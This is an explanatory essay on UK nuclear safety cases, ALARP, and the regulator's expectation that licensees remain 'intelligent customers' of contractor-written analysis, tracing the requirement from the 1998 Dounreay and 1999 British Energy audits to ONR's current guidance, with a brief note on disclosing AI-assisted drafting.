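# Intelligent customers and contractor-written safety cases: from UK nuclear sites and the Nimrod to AI deployers

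## Safety cases, the organisations that own them, and the contractors who write them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the United Kingdom the operators of nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and large chemical plants must produce one, and the Ministry of Defence has required them for its ships, aircraft and land vehicles. The organisation legally responsible for safety, known as the dutyholder, may pay outsiders to write the document. But it remains responsible, so British nuclear regulators expect it to keep enough in-house expertise to commission the work, question it and decide whether to accept it. They call an organisation that can do this an "intelligent customer". The Ministry of Defence fell short of much the same standard with the Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft, one of which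 was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 service personnel. Hospitals, banks and government departments now face a similar problem when they use artificial intelligence (AI) relying on the developer's assurances.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compared six British industries and found that safety case law had usually followed a disaster. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the offshore industry adopted a formal safety case requirement as a result. Cullen thought a safety case should mainly assure operators that they had been systematic about keeping their installation safe, and that satisfying the regulator should be secondary. This matters when contractors write safety cases, because a case that a consultant writes for the regulator can pass between the two of them without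 teaching the operator much.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, issued *Safety cases*, a new guide for its inspectors. It tells them to look for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the dutyholder must show to be true, for instance that a reactor's fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal running and foreseeable faults. The argument is the reasoning that links the claim to the evidence, which consists of facts such as calculations, test results and records of how the equipment has behaved.

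A smaller example is a plant with an oil-lubricated cooling pump, where a seized bearing could heat the oil until it catches fire. The safety case claims that no failure of this pump will start a fire that stops the plant's cooling. The argument is that a failing bearing warms up over several minutes, and a sensor cuts the motor before the oil is hot enough to ignite. If the sensor also fails, a fire-resistant wall protects the standby pump next door. The evidence is bearing tests, the sensor's calibration records, a calculation of how fast the oil heats, and the certificate for the wall. The case also assumes a particular grade of oil and a particular interval between sensor checks.

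Those assumptions depend on daily work at the site. If the stores department switches to a cheaper oil that ignites at a lower temperature, the safety case's claim no longer follows, even though the document hasn't changed. Somebody on the site has to know that the argument depended on the oil. ONR therefore expects a safety case to result in things people can put into practice, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules, instructions and training. It also expects the people who use the case to help prepare it.

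A nuclear safety case is a set of documents, usually headed by an overall safety report, with reports on individual facilities beneath it and a large base of analyses, test data and training records under those. ONR prescribes no layout or notation. Early in design, a safety case is mostly a statement of intentions and principles, but by the time the plant operates it needs developed arguments supported by evidence. At every stage, ONR wants the case to identify its weak points, including optimistic assumptions and gaps in knowledge.

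Sujan and colleagues noted that there was little evidence that safety cases were effective as a regulatory tool, and recorded the criticism that poor practice had turned some of them into box-ticking. Their review was a rapid one that industry specialists carried out in early 2011, so it describes practice better than it measures results.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Some British safety law is prescriptive. A nuclear operator may not expose a worker to more than 20 millisieverts of radiation a year, or a member of the public to more than 1, whatever the cost of compliance. In the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, however, Parliament set a goal as the central duty. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The dutyholder chooses how to reach that goal and must be able to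 show that it has. Supporters of this approach commonly argued that under detailed rulebooks, companies met the rules without understanding their risks, and the rules lagged behind the technology.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator, reproduces the key passage. The judge said that "a computation must be made by the owner", weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The defendant is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the risk is insignificant beside it.

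In ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the test is what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do it. For the pump, the owner could use a lubricant that does not burn. ONR prefers measures that remove a hazard to measures that control it, and gives a switch to non-flammable hydraulic fluid as an example. The owner would then have to make the change, or explain why the cost and disruption would be grossly disproportionate to the fire risk that remains. ONR does not consider whether a particular dutyholder can afford the measure. Where the hazard is ordinary and the industry has a settled way of dealing with it, following that "relevant good practice" will often be enough, though no law requires it.

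A drawback of goal-setting is that it sets no clear point at which the work is finished. Industry representatives told the UK government that they struggled to decide when "enough evidence is enough", a phrase that recurs in the government's *Ways of Working* (2025). In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, John Fingleton (2025), an economist whom the Prime Minister appointed to review nuclear regulation, described ALARP as sometimes working like a ratchet, with each improvement becoming the minimum for the next. His clearest example is a Japanese-designed boiling water reactor submitted for British approval with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for the type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a station with a fundamentally different design. One alternative discussed would have needed a structure 230 metres long. The original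 layout was eventually accepted, after much time and money had been spent.

The wording of the test is in dispute too. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a note on the review by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judge in *Quantum v Baker* who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Fingleton wanted to replace it with a plain test of proportionality. The government promised to define the term in legislation and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. But *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in late September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations.

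One of Fingleton's observations matters more than the argument over wording to an owner deciding whether to use contractors. He found dutyholders reluctant to defend their own judgement of a risk even when the regulator's challenge was plainly over-cautious, and he attributed some of their reliance on official guidance to a shortage of in-house expertise. He did not cite the industry responses he gathered, so readers cannot check how common this is. It is plausible, though, because a company has to understand both the hazard and its own plant to tell an inspector that a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate. A company without that understanding has good reason to agree and pay for the safeguard.

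### Why the duty cannot be bought out

On a nuclear site the dutyholder is the licensee, the company that holds the site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. ONR attaches conditions to every licence. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and ONR expects that case to show that risks are ALARP.

The Act places the duty to comply on the licensee, so, according to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the licensee cannot delegate its overall responsibility to contractors, service providers or anyone else who works on its behalf. Suppliers have some legal duties of their own, because the 1974 Act also binds anyone who designs, makes or supplies equipment for use at work, but these do not reduce the licensee's duty. A manager named as "safety case owner" may run the process,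 but the company remains legally responsible for an adequate case.

The government's underlying principle is that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. This also makes practical sense because the licensee runs the plant. It decides which oil goes into the pump, whether to postpone a sensor check, and when to shut down. A consultant who has delivered a report controls none of these decisions. If the analysis turns out to be wrong, a contract may let the licensee recover its money, but it will not prevent a fire.

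The ALARP test supports the same conclusion, because it weighs the risk a particular dutyholder's business creates against the sacrifice that business would make to reduce it. A contractor can calculate how likely the pump fire is and price the alternatives, but the company that creates the remaining risk has to decide whether to accept it.

### Who writes safety cases, and why owners buy them in

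Three groups commonly write safety cases. The licensee's own engineers write and maintain them, particularly for a plant that has been running for years. The company that designed the plant may write them or supply most of the analysis. Specialist consultancies take on anything from a single calculation to the whole document.

Designers are well placed to write a safety case because they know why each part is the way it is. With a new type of reactor, the designer may have to write the first one, because ONR can assess a design before any company holds a licence to build it. ONR accepts that, even after there is a licensee, the designer may hold much of the knowledge of the plant until construction starts. It still regards the designer as an outside resource, however long the relationship lasts, and expects the licensee to build up its own knowledge as the project advances.

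Another reason is that specialists are scarce. Sizewell B, the last commercial reactor Britain completed, started up in 1995, and 22 years passed before work began on the ground at Hinkley Point C. In the meantime, according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), most of the skilled workforce retired, changed industry or went abroad. The government now expects the sector to need to fill 24,000 additional jobs by 2030. A site that needs a specialist in earthquake loads for two months every few years will find it hard to recruit one, and harder to keep that person busy.

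The amount of work also varies over time. Licensees must review their safety cases periodically, and ONR would want a robust justification for a gap of more than ten years. Its indicative timetable for one such review begins about two years before the licensee submits it and ends about three years afterwards, when the last improvements are complete. A major modification, or the move from operating a plant to dismantling it, also temporarily increases the work. If owners hired enough permanent staff for the busiest periods, many would be idle at other times, so owners bring in consultants. ONR allows licensees to instead review different topics in rotation throughout the decade, which spreads out the work so that a permanent team can do more of it.

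All of these are respectable reasons, and ONR's guidance permits the practice. Ministers have sounded more hostile. The government's 2026 response to Fingleton promised safety cases that dutyholders own and understand, "not developed by consultancies to tick boxes for regulators", but its implementation plan does not ban consultants. The plan aims for shorter documents that operators use, with new methods in place by mid-2027. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives from the site operators have committed to simpler safety case structures. Fingleton had asked for cases "derived by, and for, the dutyholders", which leaves room for outside help so long as the dutyholder does the deriving. Shortening the documents should help with that, because managers can more easily read and challenge a short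 case, whoever drafted it.

ONR's June 2026 guide includes, for the first time, expectations for safety cases prepared with the help of AI. The case should state where and how the dutyholder used AI, including for drafting text or assembling arguments, and the dutyholder must satisfy itself that the material is fit for its purpose. ONR thus treats AI-generated text much as it treats text from a consultancy, which the licensee may use but must answer for.

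### What the owner must still be able to do

A licensee that lets contractors write its safety case must be able to do more than sign it, because otherwise it would carry a responsibility that it had no means of discharging. It need not write every part itself, since there would then be no point in allowing contractors.

The regulator's answer is the intelligent customer, an organisation that can tell when it needs work done, specify what the work should cover and how good it must be, keep control while others carry it out, and judge whether to accept the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency's shorter definition covers the competence to specify a product or service and then assess whether the supplier has delivered it. ONR's definition is broader because it includes noticing, before there is any contract, that something needs doing. For the pump, that means somebody at the plant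 realising that a new oil has reopened the question of fire.

The standard applies to the licensee as a whole, and in practice several people will share the knowledge. ONR says the licensee need not have the depth of expertise to carry out the detailed analysis itself. Its engineers might be unable to reproduce a consultant's calculation of how quickly the oil heats up, but they should be able to see that the consultant used the wrong oil, ask what happens if the sensor responds late, and understand what the answer means for how they run the plant.

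This definition comes from ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the main framework its inspectors use to judge safety cases. ONR is now revising the principles. Public consultation ran until 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to its notice in nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

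## Where the requirement came from: Dounreay in 1998 and British Energy in 1999

For decades British nuclear inspectors had little reason to ask whether an operator understood its own safety case. Most operators were government-owned bodies with secure funding and plenty of engineers, and a regulatory system that sets goals instead of detailed rules depends on such operators. In the 1990s the government reorganised the industry and sold part of it. Public and private operators cut staff and hired contractors, and inspectors began to doubt that the remaining employees could still control the work.

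The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor within HSE, led an audit of the Dounreay site in 1998 and another of British Energy in 1999. Its inspectors already used the phrase "intelligent customer", and HSE's 1994 guidance for licence applicants contained the principle behind it. In the audits they found operators losing the ability to act as intelligent customers, and in the second they set out in detail what that ability consists of.

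### Dounreay

Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, was once Britain's centre for developing fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body, held the site licence. By the 1990s its main task there was dismantling the site, though it also hoped to continue reprocessing spent fuel. In March 1995, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament's proceedings, an MP linked contractors at Dounreay to concern about the site's direction and coherence. The minister replied that UKAEA was considering bringing in more contractors, perhaps under a managing contractor, and that safety would still be subject to the site licence. UKAEA kept the licence, but whether it kept the staff it needed to meet the licence's requirements was a separate question.

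On 7 May 1998 a mechanical digger cut the electricity supply to Dounreay's Fuel Cycle Area, which processed nuclear fuel. The emergency supply also failed, and the ventilation stopped. Four days later the NII shut down all processing in the area, and on 15 May the regulators announced an audit of how UKAEA managed safety, as Ross reported in *Inspectors begin Dounreay safety audit*. The NII had planned the audit for mid-1997 but postponed it while UKAEA finished its own review.

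A team of ten arrived at the start of June, eight of them from the NII, one from elsewhere in HSE and one from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. The terms of reference, which a minister set out in Hansard (1998), began with "the effects of contractorisation", meaning the transfer of work from employees to contractors. In September the team published 143 recommendations. The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reported that the power cut had lasted 16 hours. It also quoted the team's suspicion that UKAEA had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", which is knowledge a safety case is meant to supply.

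The auditors put much of the blame on reorganisation. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* quotes their conclusion that changes over the previous four years had "so weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay" that UKAEA was poorly placed to dismantle the site. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, listed the changes as more contract staff, a loss of experienced workers and a blurring of responsibility for health and safety. When experienced employees leave and contractors take over their work, fewer employees can tell whether the contractors are doing it properly. Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, described UKAEA as "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions.

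One reactor had been shut since 1977 with about 1,000 fuel elements still inside, some of them jammed, and UKAEA had not worked out how to remove them. It had no comprehensive strategy for its radioactive waste. Its managers, who according to staff rarely walked around the plant, had accepted standards that the rest of the industry would not have accepted. Contractors were one cause among several, and some of these faults could have arisen without them. Williams called the site "currently safe", with no acute safety problems, but the government kept its ban on new commercial reprocessing. The Scottish Secretary, Donald Dewar, also barred UKAEA from reprocessing the material already there until it had dealt with every point in the audit.

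### British Energy

British Energy was a private company, and its reactors were running and earning money. The government had formed it in 1996 to take over the more modern nuclear stations. Two subsidiaries held the site licences: Nuclear Electric, with six stations in England, and Scottish Nuclear, with two in Scotland. (British Energy renamed both in January 1999, but the new names are almost identical, so the old ones are clearer.)

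Before granting the licences, the NII checked that each company had enough staff. It decided to review staff numbers in certain specialist areas and the use of contractors later. Both companies soon began programmes of job cuts, called Vision 2000 in England and Route 21 in Scotland. In 1997 and early 1998 inspectors examined how managers decided which posts could go. They asked for changes and concluded that the procedure would leave enough people if the companies followed it rigorously. By January 2000 British Energy had cut just over 1,000 jobs since privatisation, a minister told MPs (Hansard, 2000).

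The companies then began to have small problems. Their periodic safety reviews were poor, they finished promised modifications late, and some of their technical advice was weak. Inspectors pursued each problem separately until there were so many that they suspected a common cause. Meanwhile, British Energy wanted to merge the two companies' engineering teams. The NII would not agree to anything that affected safety until it had done an audit.

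HSE published the results in January 2000. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, put the full text in a US licensing file when it opposed the sale of a New Jersey reactor to a joint venture half-owned by British Energy. The inspectors had visited Nuclear Electric's headquarters in March 1999, Scottish Nuclear's in April and the main contractors in May, which let them see both sides of the relationship. They held confidential interviews with more than 250 people, including everyone at some levels of the two companies, and checked the answers against company documents.

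The inspectors found that staff at every level were committed to safety, and staff gave examples of British Energy delaying profitable work to finish safety projects. The experienced engineers were uniformly good. Some managers had argued successfully for smaller cuts, and some groups thought the reorganisation had made them more effective. The civil engineers checked contractors' designs so thoroughly that the inspectors compared their checks to a second verification.

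British Energy, however, had based the job cuts on a forecast that as a private company it would do less engineering work, such as plant modifications, and would need fewer people. At Nuclear Electric, staff left but the workload did not fall. Managers filled the gaps with contractors, some of them former employees who had recently taken voluntary severance. The remaining staff had to supervise the contractors on top of their own safety work. Many worked long hours and did not record them all, so the company could not measure how overloaded it was.

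Scottish Nuclear had been more careful, keeping people in post until their work had ended. But it had badly underestimated how much unplanned work would arise, and it relied on contractors even more heavily.

Nuclear Electric had come to rely on a single expert in some specialist subjects. Some of these experts had already left for other jobs, and the company had struggled to replace them. The inspectors warned it not to assume that it could always hire nuclear specialists on the open market. They also found that it had never defined the minimum set of skills it needed as a licensee, so it was cutting staff without knowing which skills it had to keep.

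The procedure the NII had approved did not prevent this, because managers had loosened it in use. It was supposed to set conditions that a department had to meet before someone could leave. In some cases "provide a trained replacement" had become "provide training", which a department could promise to do later. Inspectors also found approvals that managers had signed after the person had left.

Scottish Nuclear did keep a register of posts that required suitably qualified and experienced people (SQEP), with the names of those who could fill them. The inspectors liked the idea, but the company had no consistent criteria for adding people or for removing those who had stopped practising. In some subjects everyone on the register was a contractor, and at least one subject had nobody. Directors had told the inspectors that they would make sure no contractor knew more about a subject than the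 licensees did, but it is hard to see how they could have done so in the subjects that only contractors covered.

Neither company had a policy on when to use contractors, for what work, or how closely to monitor them. Nuclear Electric called its closest contractors "partners". One of these, which worked on whether critical structures were sound, was subcontracting work, and the inspectors wanted an urgent check that this was appropriate and that everyone involved was competent. They found only one manager who had anything formal written down about the intelligent customer role, though they had expected the company to have defined it well, given how much it used outside firms.

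The inspectors' standard also applied to the proposed merger. British Energy planned to keep two licensees but have one central team advise all the stations, so a Nuclear Electric engineer could have advised on a Scottish Nuclear reactor. Since each licensee had to control its own operations, the NII wanted to know how the receiving company would review such advice, even though it came from a sister company. The NII suggested that the simplest solution was to merge the two licensees into one.

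A leaked draft of the audit had caused controversy in 1999. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, it recorded that about a fifth of the workforce had gone, that one fire protection specialist covered eight sites, and that nobody worked on severe accident analysis. Nuclear Engineering International reported that British Energy dismissed as "nonsense" a newspaper claim that Sizewell would have no one qualified to handle a severe accident, and pointed out that the draft was about technical support staff rather than crews at particular stations. The published version contains none of those figures, but in it the inspectors told Nuclear Electric to strengthen its severe accident expertise and to reconsider its decision to abolish the post of company fire safety officer. The draft seems to have been right about where the company lacked expertise, whether or not its figures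 were exact.

### The two questions in Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the British Energy audit sets out the guidance the inspectors used to judge whether a group of staff was an intelligent customer. The group had to understand the safety basis on which the company ran its plant, including what was in the safety case and what was missing from it. The inspectors were not interested in how well the group managed contracts commercially.

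Finding what a safety case leaves out is the harder part. The pump safety case described earlier covers a bearing that overheats. An engineer who knows oil-lubricated machinery might ask about a cracked pipe spraying oil onto a hot surface, which the bearing sensor would never detect. A careful reader without that background could check every line and approve the case, because everything in it is correct.

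The group also had to see how the strengths and weaknesses of a case change over time, and to notice where the plant no longer matched what the case assumed. Such people are needed even when records are good because, in the inspectors' view, only qualified and experienced staff have the knowledge to interpret records and apply them to a new situation.

They believed that this knowledge fades without practice, so in-house specialists should keep doing technical work themselves, take part in research, and do the original thinking about the hazards particular to their plant. The specialists should also know what they don't know and how much it matters to the decision. The inspectors applied the same idea to software, telling Nuclear Electric to define the expertise it needed to be an "intelligent user" of every computer code in its safety analysis.

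They offered two questions to test a group. The first, which they called the simplest, was "could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" The second was when the group had last done such work. It is easy to say yes to the first in good faith, so the second is a useful check because it has to be answered with a date.

Elsewhere in the appendix, the inspectors accepted that an in-house team might be unable to do some of the work, as long as it could specify that work, lead the contractors who did it, and review the results. That is close to ONR's position today. Read literally, the first question is stricter. It would rule out hiring a contractor for anything the owner could not do itself, which is one of the main reasons to hire one. The two questions therefore work better as a warning sign than as a pass mark. A team that answers no is not necessarily unfit, but it should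 be able to explain how it would recognise a bad piece of work.

The appendix makes it harder to save money. Specialists need time to keep up their own skills as well as to supervise contractors, so a company needs enough of them to do both, with some spare for unexpected problems such as a new technical issue or a resignation. It also has to recruit well in advance, because such people take years to develop.

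### A halt to the cuts, and Licence Condition 36

The NII required both companies to stop their planned staff reductions until they could show that their forecasts of work were reliable and that their procedure for approving cuts would not harm safety. They had four weeks to produce action plans for the audit's 103 recommendations, one of which was for Scottish Nuclear to "recover" its full in-house intelligent customer capability.

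The inspectors said they had found nothing that challenged the immediate safety of the reactors, and that they did not oppose contracting as long as it left licensees able to meet their responsibilities. They halted a commercial programme because of the effects they expected it to have over the medium and long term. They had no accident to cite and no measurement of how much risk the cuts had added. After the draft leaked, the NII said, "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late." The inspectors argued that damage from losing expertise is slow to show, and that a company cannot quickly rebuild what it has lost.

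By the time the audit came out, HSE had also changed the rules. The UK Government's *UK Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, submitted in 2001, explains that HSE had previously controlled reorganisations through voluntary agreements with licensees and through licence conditions meant for quality assurance and equipment modifications. Licensees were proposing larger and more frequent changes, and were showing signs of resisting these controls when they might delay commercial plans. In 1999 HSE decided that it needed a licence condition specifically for reorganisations.

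HSE attached Condition 36 to every nuclear site licence at the end of July 1999, about two months after the British Energy interviews ended and six months before it published the findings. The main requirements took effect in April 2000. The condition requires a licensee to consider the safety implications before it changes its organisation or resources. If a badly planned or executed change could have a significant effect on safety, HSE could demand a safety case for the change and block it until satisfied. Replacing an engineer who understood a piece of equipment could therefore need the same kind of justification as changing the equipment itself.

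HSE also wanted each licensee to establish a baseline against which to judge later changes. This was a reasoned statement of the size, structure and experience its organisation needed. Licensees could not assume their existing structure was adequate. This addressed the fault at Nuclear Electric, which had been making cuts from a starting point nobody had justified. Licensees also had to take contractor support into account, keep a register of changes, divide complicated reorganisations into stages, and get HSE's agreement before each new stage.

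HSE refused to set a minimum number of staff because the right number would depend on the skills a licensee kept and how much bought-in expertise it had to control. A fixed minimum would also have contradicted a system that leaves licensees to justify their own decisions. All the licensees submitted arrangements by April 2000, and HSE approved them, although it accepted preliminary baselines from some licensees, who would strengthen them over the following year.

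The condition applied to state-owned sites as well as private ones. Williams, the chief inspector, told a parliamentary committee that he had seen no significant difference in how public and private operators responded to regulation, according to edie, an environmental news service. He was worried about economic pressure to reduce staff, whoever owned the company. Dounreay had shown similar problems under state ownership.

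### What the two operators did next

British Energy accepted the main findings, but fixing the problems took longer than the NII would have liked. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* summarised an early HSE progress report in which inspectors had closed 6 of the 103 recommendations. British Energy had sent evidence on another 7 and was working on 46 more. The inspectors had not yet seen an initial proposal for 30. They called this pace normal for a large audit, since they wanted proof that each improvement worked, and they did not expect to finish before the end of 2002. Meanwhile, the halt on cutting safety-related staff stayed in force.

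On paper, the changes were substantial. The companies reviewed their skills from scratch and built a common register of technical roles and the people qualified for them. Where few people covered a subject, managers needed a contingency plan and senior approval. A new contracting procedure required them to consider reasons for not using a contractor, such as keeping a skill in-house. Before signing a contract, they had to show that enough employees were available to manage it, and the company's own engineers had to review the work when it arrived. British Energy also reported that it had now achieved the fall in workload that the original cuts depended on. The NII wanted to see the new planning system cope with unexpected work before accepting that the problem was solved.

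At Dounreay, UKAEA published an action plan on 30 November 1998, which Dewar called an encouraging first step on a long journey (Hansard, 1998). In the plan, UKAEA accepted the need for a "culture change" but stressed the auditors' conclusion that the site was safe and under proper control. The regulators had signed off 89 of the 143 recommendations by 2001. UKAEA also produced a plan for restoring the whole site, which the regulators considered its most important response, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In UKAEA's announcement, *Dounreay Praised For Implementing Nearly 143 Recommendations For Improvement*, its chief executive called the audit "a turning point for Dounreay". Regulators closed the last of the recommendations by April 2008, nearly ten years after the digger cut the cable, according to HSE's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site*. Some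 of the recommended work was still unfinished.

Dounreay's present operator has since been moving some work back in-house. NRS Dounreay (2025) announced that about 80 employees of three contractors would join its staff on 1 April 2026. Condition 36, now titled "Organisational capability", still applies there. In June 2026 inspectors checked the site against it during a visit about safety leadership and culture, and rated it green (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2026).

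## What the regulator now requires of a nuclear licensee

In 1999 the inspectors' guidance on intelligent customers filled one appendix of an audit report. ONR now has a set of guides on the subject, and it issued the current version of the main one, on core safety and intelligent customer capability, in July 2024. The guide contains seven principles about contractors. A licensee must keep enough capability of its own to control nuclear safety, and it remains accountable for all the work that others do for it. It must have a policy on when to use contractors, and it must have an intelligent customer for whatever they do. It must also choose competent contractors, make sure their staff understand why the work matters to nuclear safety, and check that the work is good enough in practice.

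These guides advise inspectors and do not bind licensees, but the licence conditions behind them do. Condition 12, for example, allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety, and ONR applies it to suppliers' staff anywhere in the world. *LC 26* (2025), ONR's guide to the condition on supervising operations, states that if a contractor on the site breaks a licence condition, the licensee is guilty of an offence too.

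### What must stay inside the company

A licensee's core safety capability is the knowledge, experience and staff that let it stay in control of nuclear safety at all times. ONR expects it to include operators and managers as well as technical staff who understand the design and the safety case. Being an intelligent customer is only one part of this capability, because a company could be good at buying analysis and still lack the operators to run the plant as assumed in the analysis.

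The licensee sets out the staff it needs in its nuclear baseline, which came in with Condition 36. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes the baseline as an expression of "the people safety case" and lets an established licensee cite a good operating record as evidence for it.

To build a baseline, the licensee lists every activity that could harm nuclear safety if done badly, including those whose harm might not show for years. It identifies the roles that each activity needs, assigns them to posts, works out how many people each post needs, and compares the result with the people it has. Safety case authors and independent reviewers belong on the baseline alongside control room staff, even if they manage nobody.

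The baseline can't list every post with some link to nuclear safety. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the industry's own guide from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, gives the example of a canteen, which arguably supports nuclear safety because it feeds the people who do the work. The forum thinks that treating every part of the company this way could make safety worse by taking effort from the posts that matter most. It also warns against listing only the staff needed to shut the plant down safely. The baseline should describe an organisation that can do all its normal work and cope with foreseeable emergencies.

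ONR requires more than a name beside every role, because one person may hold several roles and be away for part of the year. If a task takes three people's full time and each person is available for three-quarters of the year, the licensee needs four people. Nobody should both carry out an activity and oversee it. ONR does not expect a detailed study of every task, which would be impracticable. It puts more weight on warning signs such as maintenance backlogs and excessive hours. Excessive hours would have been hard to detect at Nuclear Electric, where staff did not record all their overtime.

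The baseline also determines when a licensee must assess a change of staff under Condition 36. Replacing one competent employee with another in the same post needs no assessment, but replacing an employee with an equally competent contractor may. ONR thus treats the loss of an employee as a possible safety matter even when someone else can do the job.

ONR calls the board the "ultimate" intelligent customer. Directors must own the policy on contractors, monitor how well the contractors' work is going, and be trained for the role. They cannot reasonably be expected to check a fire calculation, but they should be able to find out which parts of the safety case nobody in the company could explain without asking a supplier.

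A board can also lose control to its owners. In December 2021 ONR reviewed the shareholder agreement for Sizewell C, a planned station of two large reactors in Suffolk. It gave the holding company control of key safety and security policies that the company applying for the licence should have controlled. ONR was content with most of the application but would not grant a licence on those terms. The shareholders adopted a new agreement in November 2022. ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) records that this corrected the fault and recommends granting the licence.

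### The design authority and the outside designer

Within the core safety capability, one group, the design authority, is responsible for knowing the plant's design and why it is safe. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) sets out the requirements for this group. It must be independent of the managers who run the plant, since they have an interest in keeping it running, and its head must have a line to the board. It can approve or reject any proposed change to the design, and it can recommend that the plant stop operating. It normally does not own the safety case, which ONR prefers the people who operate the plant to own.

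The design authority also decides what to do with parts that don't meet their specification. If a supplier makes a vessel that departs from the specification, the supplier should report it, and the design authority either accepts the vessel as it is or sends it back for more work. A project contractor may settle minor cases, but the design authority must be told of them and be able to overrule the contractor. Otherwise, a series of small decisions that each looked harmless could gradually make the plant different from the one the safety case describes.

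Few licensees can hold detailed knowledge of every system in a reactor. ONR therefore lets the design authority assign some of that knowledge to a "responsible designer", usually the company that designed the system. The contract must oblige the designer to keep its knowledge and skills up to date, and must let the licensee inspect them. The licensee must also prevent the designer from settling matters with plant operators without the design authority knowing. It also needs a plan in case it loses the designer through insolvency or a takeover, which is a serious prospect for a plant that may run for decades.

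The designer of a new reactor at first holds most of the knowledge about it. ONR expects the licensee to have a strategy for how much of that knowledge to take over at each stage, and when. ONR says the licensee may need to stop at the start of a new phase and confirm that it has the right people for it.

The design authority needs more than the drawings. ONR wants it to have, among other things, "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is", along with the research behind the design, its limits, and the assumptions made at each step. In the pump example, a drawing would show how thick the fire-resistant wall is, but not whether the designer chose that thickness to resist fire, to hold up the floor above or to shield people from radiation. An engineer who wants to drill through the wall needs to know. Records can preserve some of this knowledge, but ONR counts people's expertise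 as part of it too, so it also wants succession plans for specialists.

Sizewell C had started on this by the time it was ready for a licence. According to ONR, the company had analysed its upcoming design work and, as a result, added engineers who understood flooding. It had also appointed a head of design authority and a safety case manager.

At defence sites, by contrast, the design authority for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads is separate from the licensee, which must co-operate intelligently with it.

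### Deciding what to buy

In 1999, British Energy had no policy on when to use contractors. ONR now expects every licensee to have one, often called a "make or buy" policy, which covers the short- and long-term effects on nuclear safety. Cost may influence the choice but must not override safety. ONR accepts that some established licensees have come to rely on contractors without ever deciding to, but they must still justify that reliance.

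The harm from contracting out is likely to come in the long term. A company loses no expertise by contracting out a single fire study, but after ten years of such contracts its last fire engineer may have retired without anybody noticing that the post mattered. ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to several well-known failures, including the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

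The licensee therefore has to assess where it depends on a particular supplier or person, which ONR calls a vulnerability assessment. The risk is greater when few firms offer the service, other customers are competing for it, or the work requires knowledge of that particular site. If only one contractor can maintain an essential system, the licensee must explain why it accepted this and what it would do if the contract ended. The assessment also covers the licensee's own staff, including any subject that only one employee understands and any group of specialists who are all close to retirement.

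A licensee can accurately list its dependence on a single specialist for years without recruiting a second, so ONR also asks for actions to reduce each dependence and for managers to follow them up.

### Contractors who count as in-house

Some contractors work inside a licensee for years, go through its induction and competence checks, follow its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee. ONR calls them embedded contractors and lets them form part of the core safety capability, and even act as the intelligent customer. European regulators' common standards require a licensee to keep the staff who understand its safety case "in house", so ONR in effect takes "in house" to mean working within the organisation, not necessarily on its payroll.

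According to the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, a contractor who writes safety cases in a continuing role goes on the baseline, and so may one who works for a long period on the safety case for a new facility. A contractor hired to write safety cases during an unusually busy period does not, and an intelligent customer must supervise that person's work. Two people writing similar documents for the same consultancy could therefore be counted differently, one as part of the licensee's own capability and the other as outside help.

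This rule is practical, but it leaves a doubt about independence, because a contractor may be doing the intelligent customer's job of judging contractors. If the embedded engineer's employer also sells analysis to the site, the engineer may have to reject a colleague's work. ONR's ban on overseeing one's own activity might cover some of these cases, but neither of its guides has a specific rule against judging work by one's own employer. The engineer may also leave, since a consultancy can move its people to a client that pays more.

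ONR accepts that direct employment is generally the most secure arrangement. Where a licensee uses other people, it must show that they cannot be withdrawn without arrangements for continuity. ONR also wants the baseline to show which posts contractors hold, and it wants the licensee to have enough direct employees to keep the capability at the right level. It sets no minimum proportion of direct employees, for much the same reason HSE refused to set a minimum number of staff in 1999.

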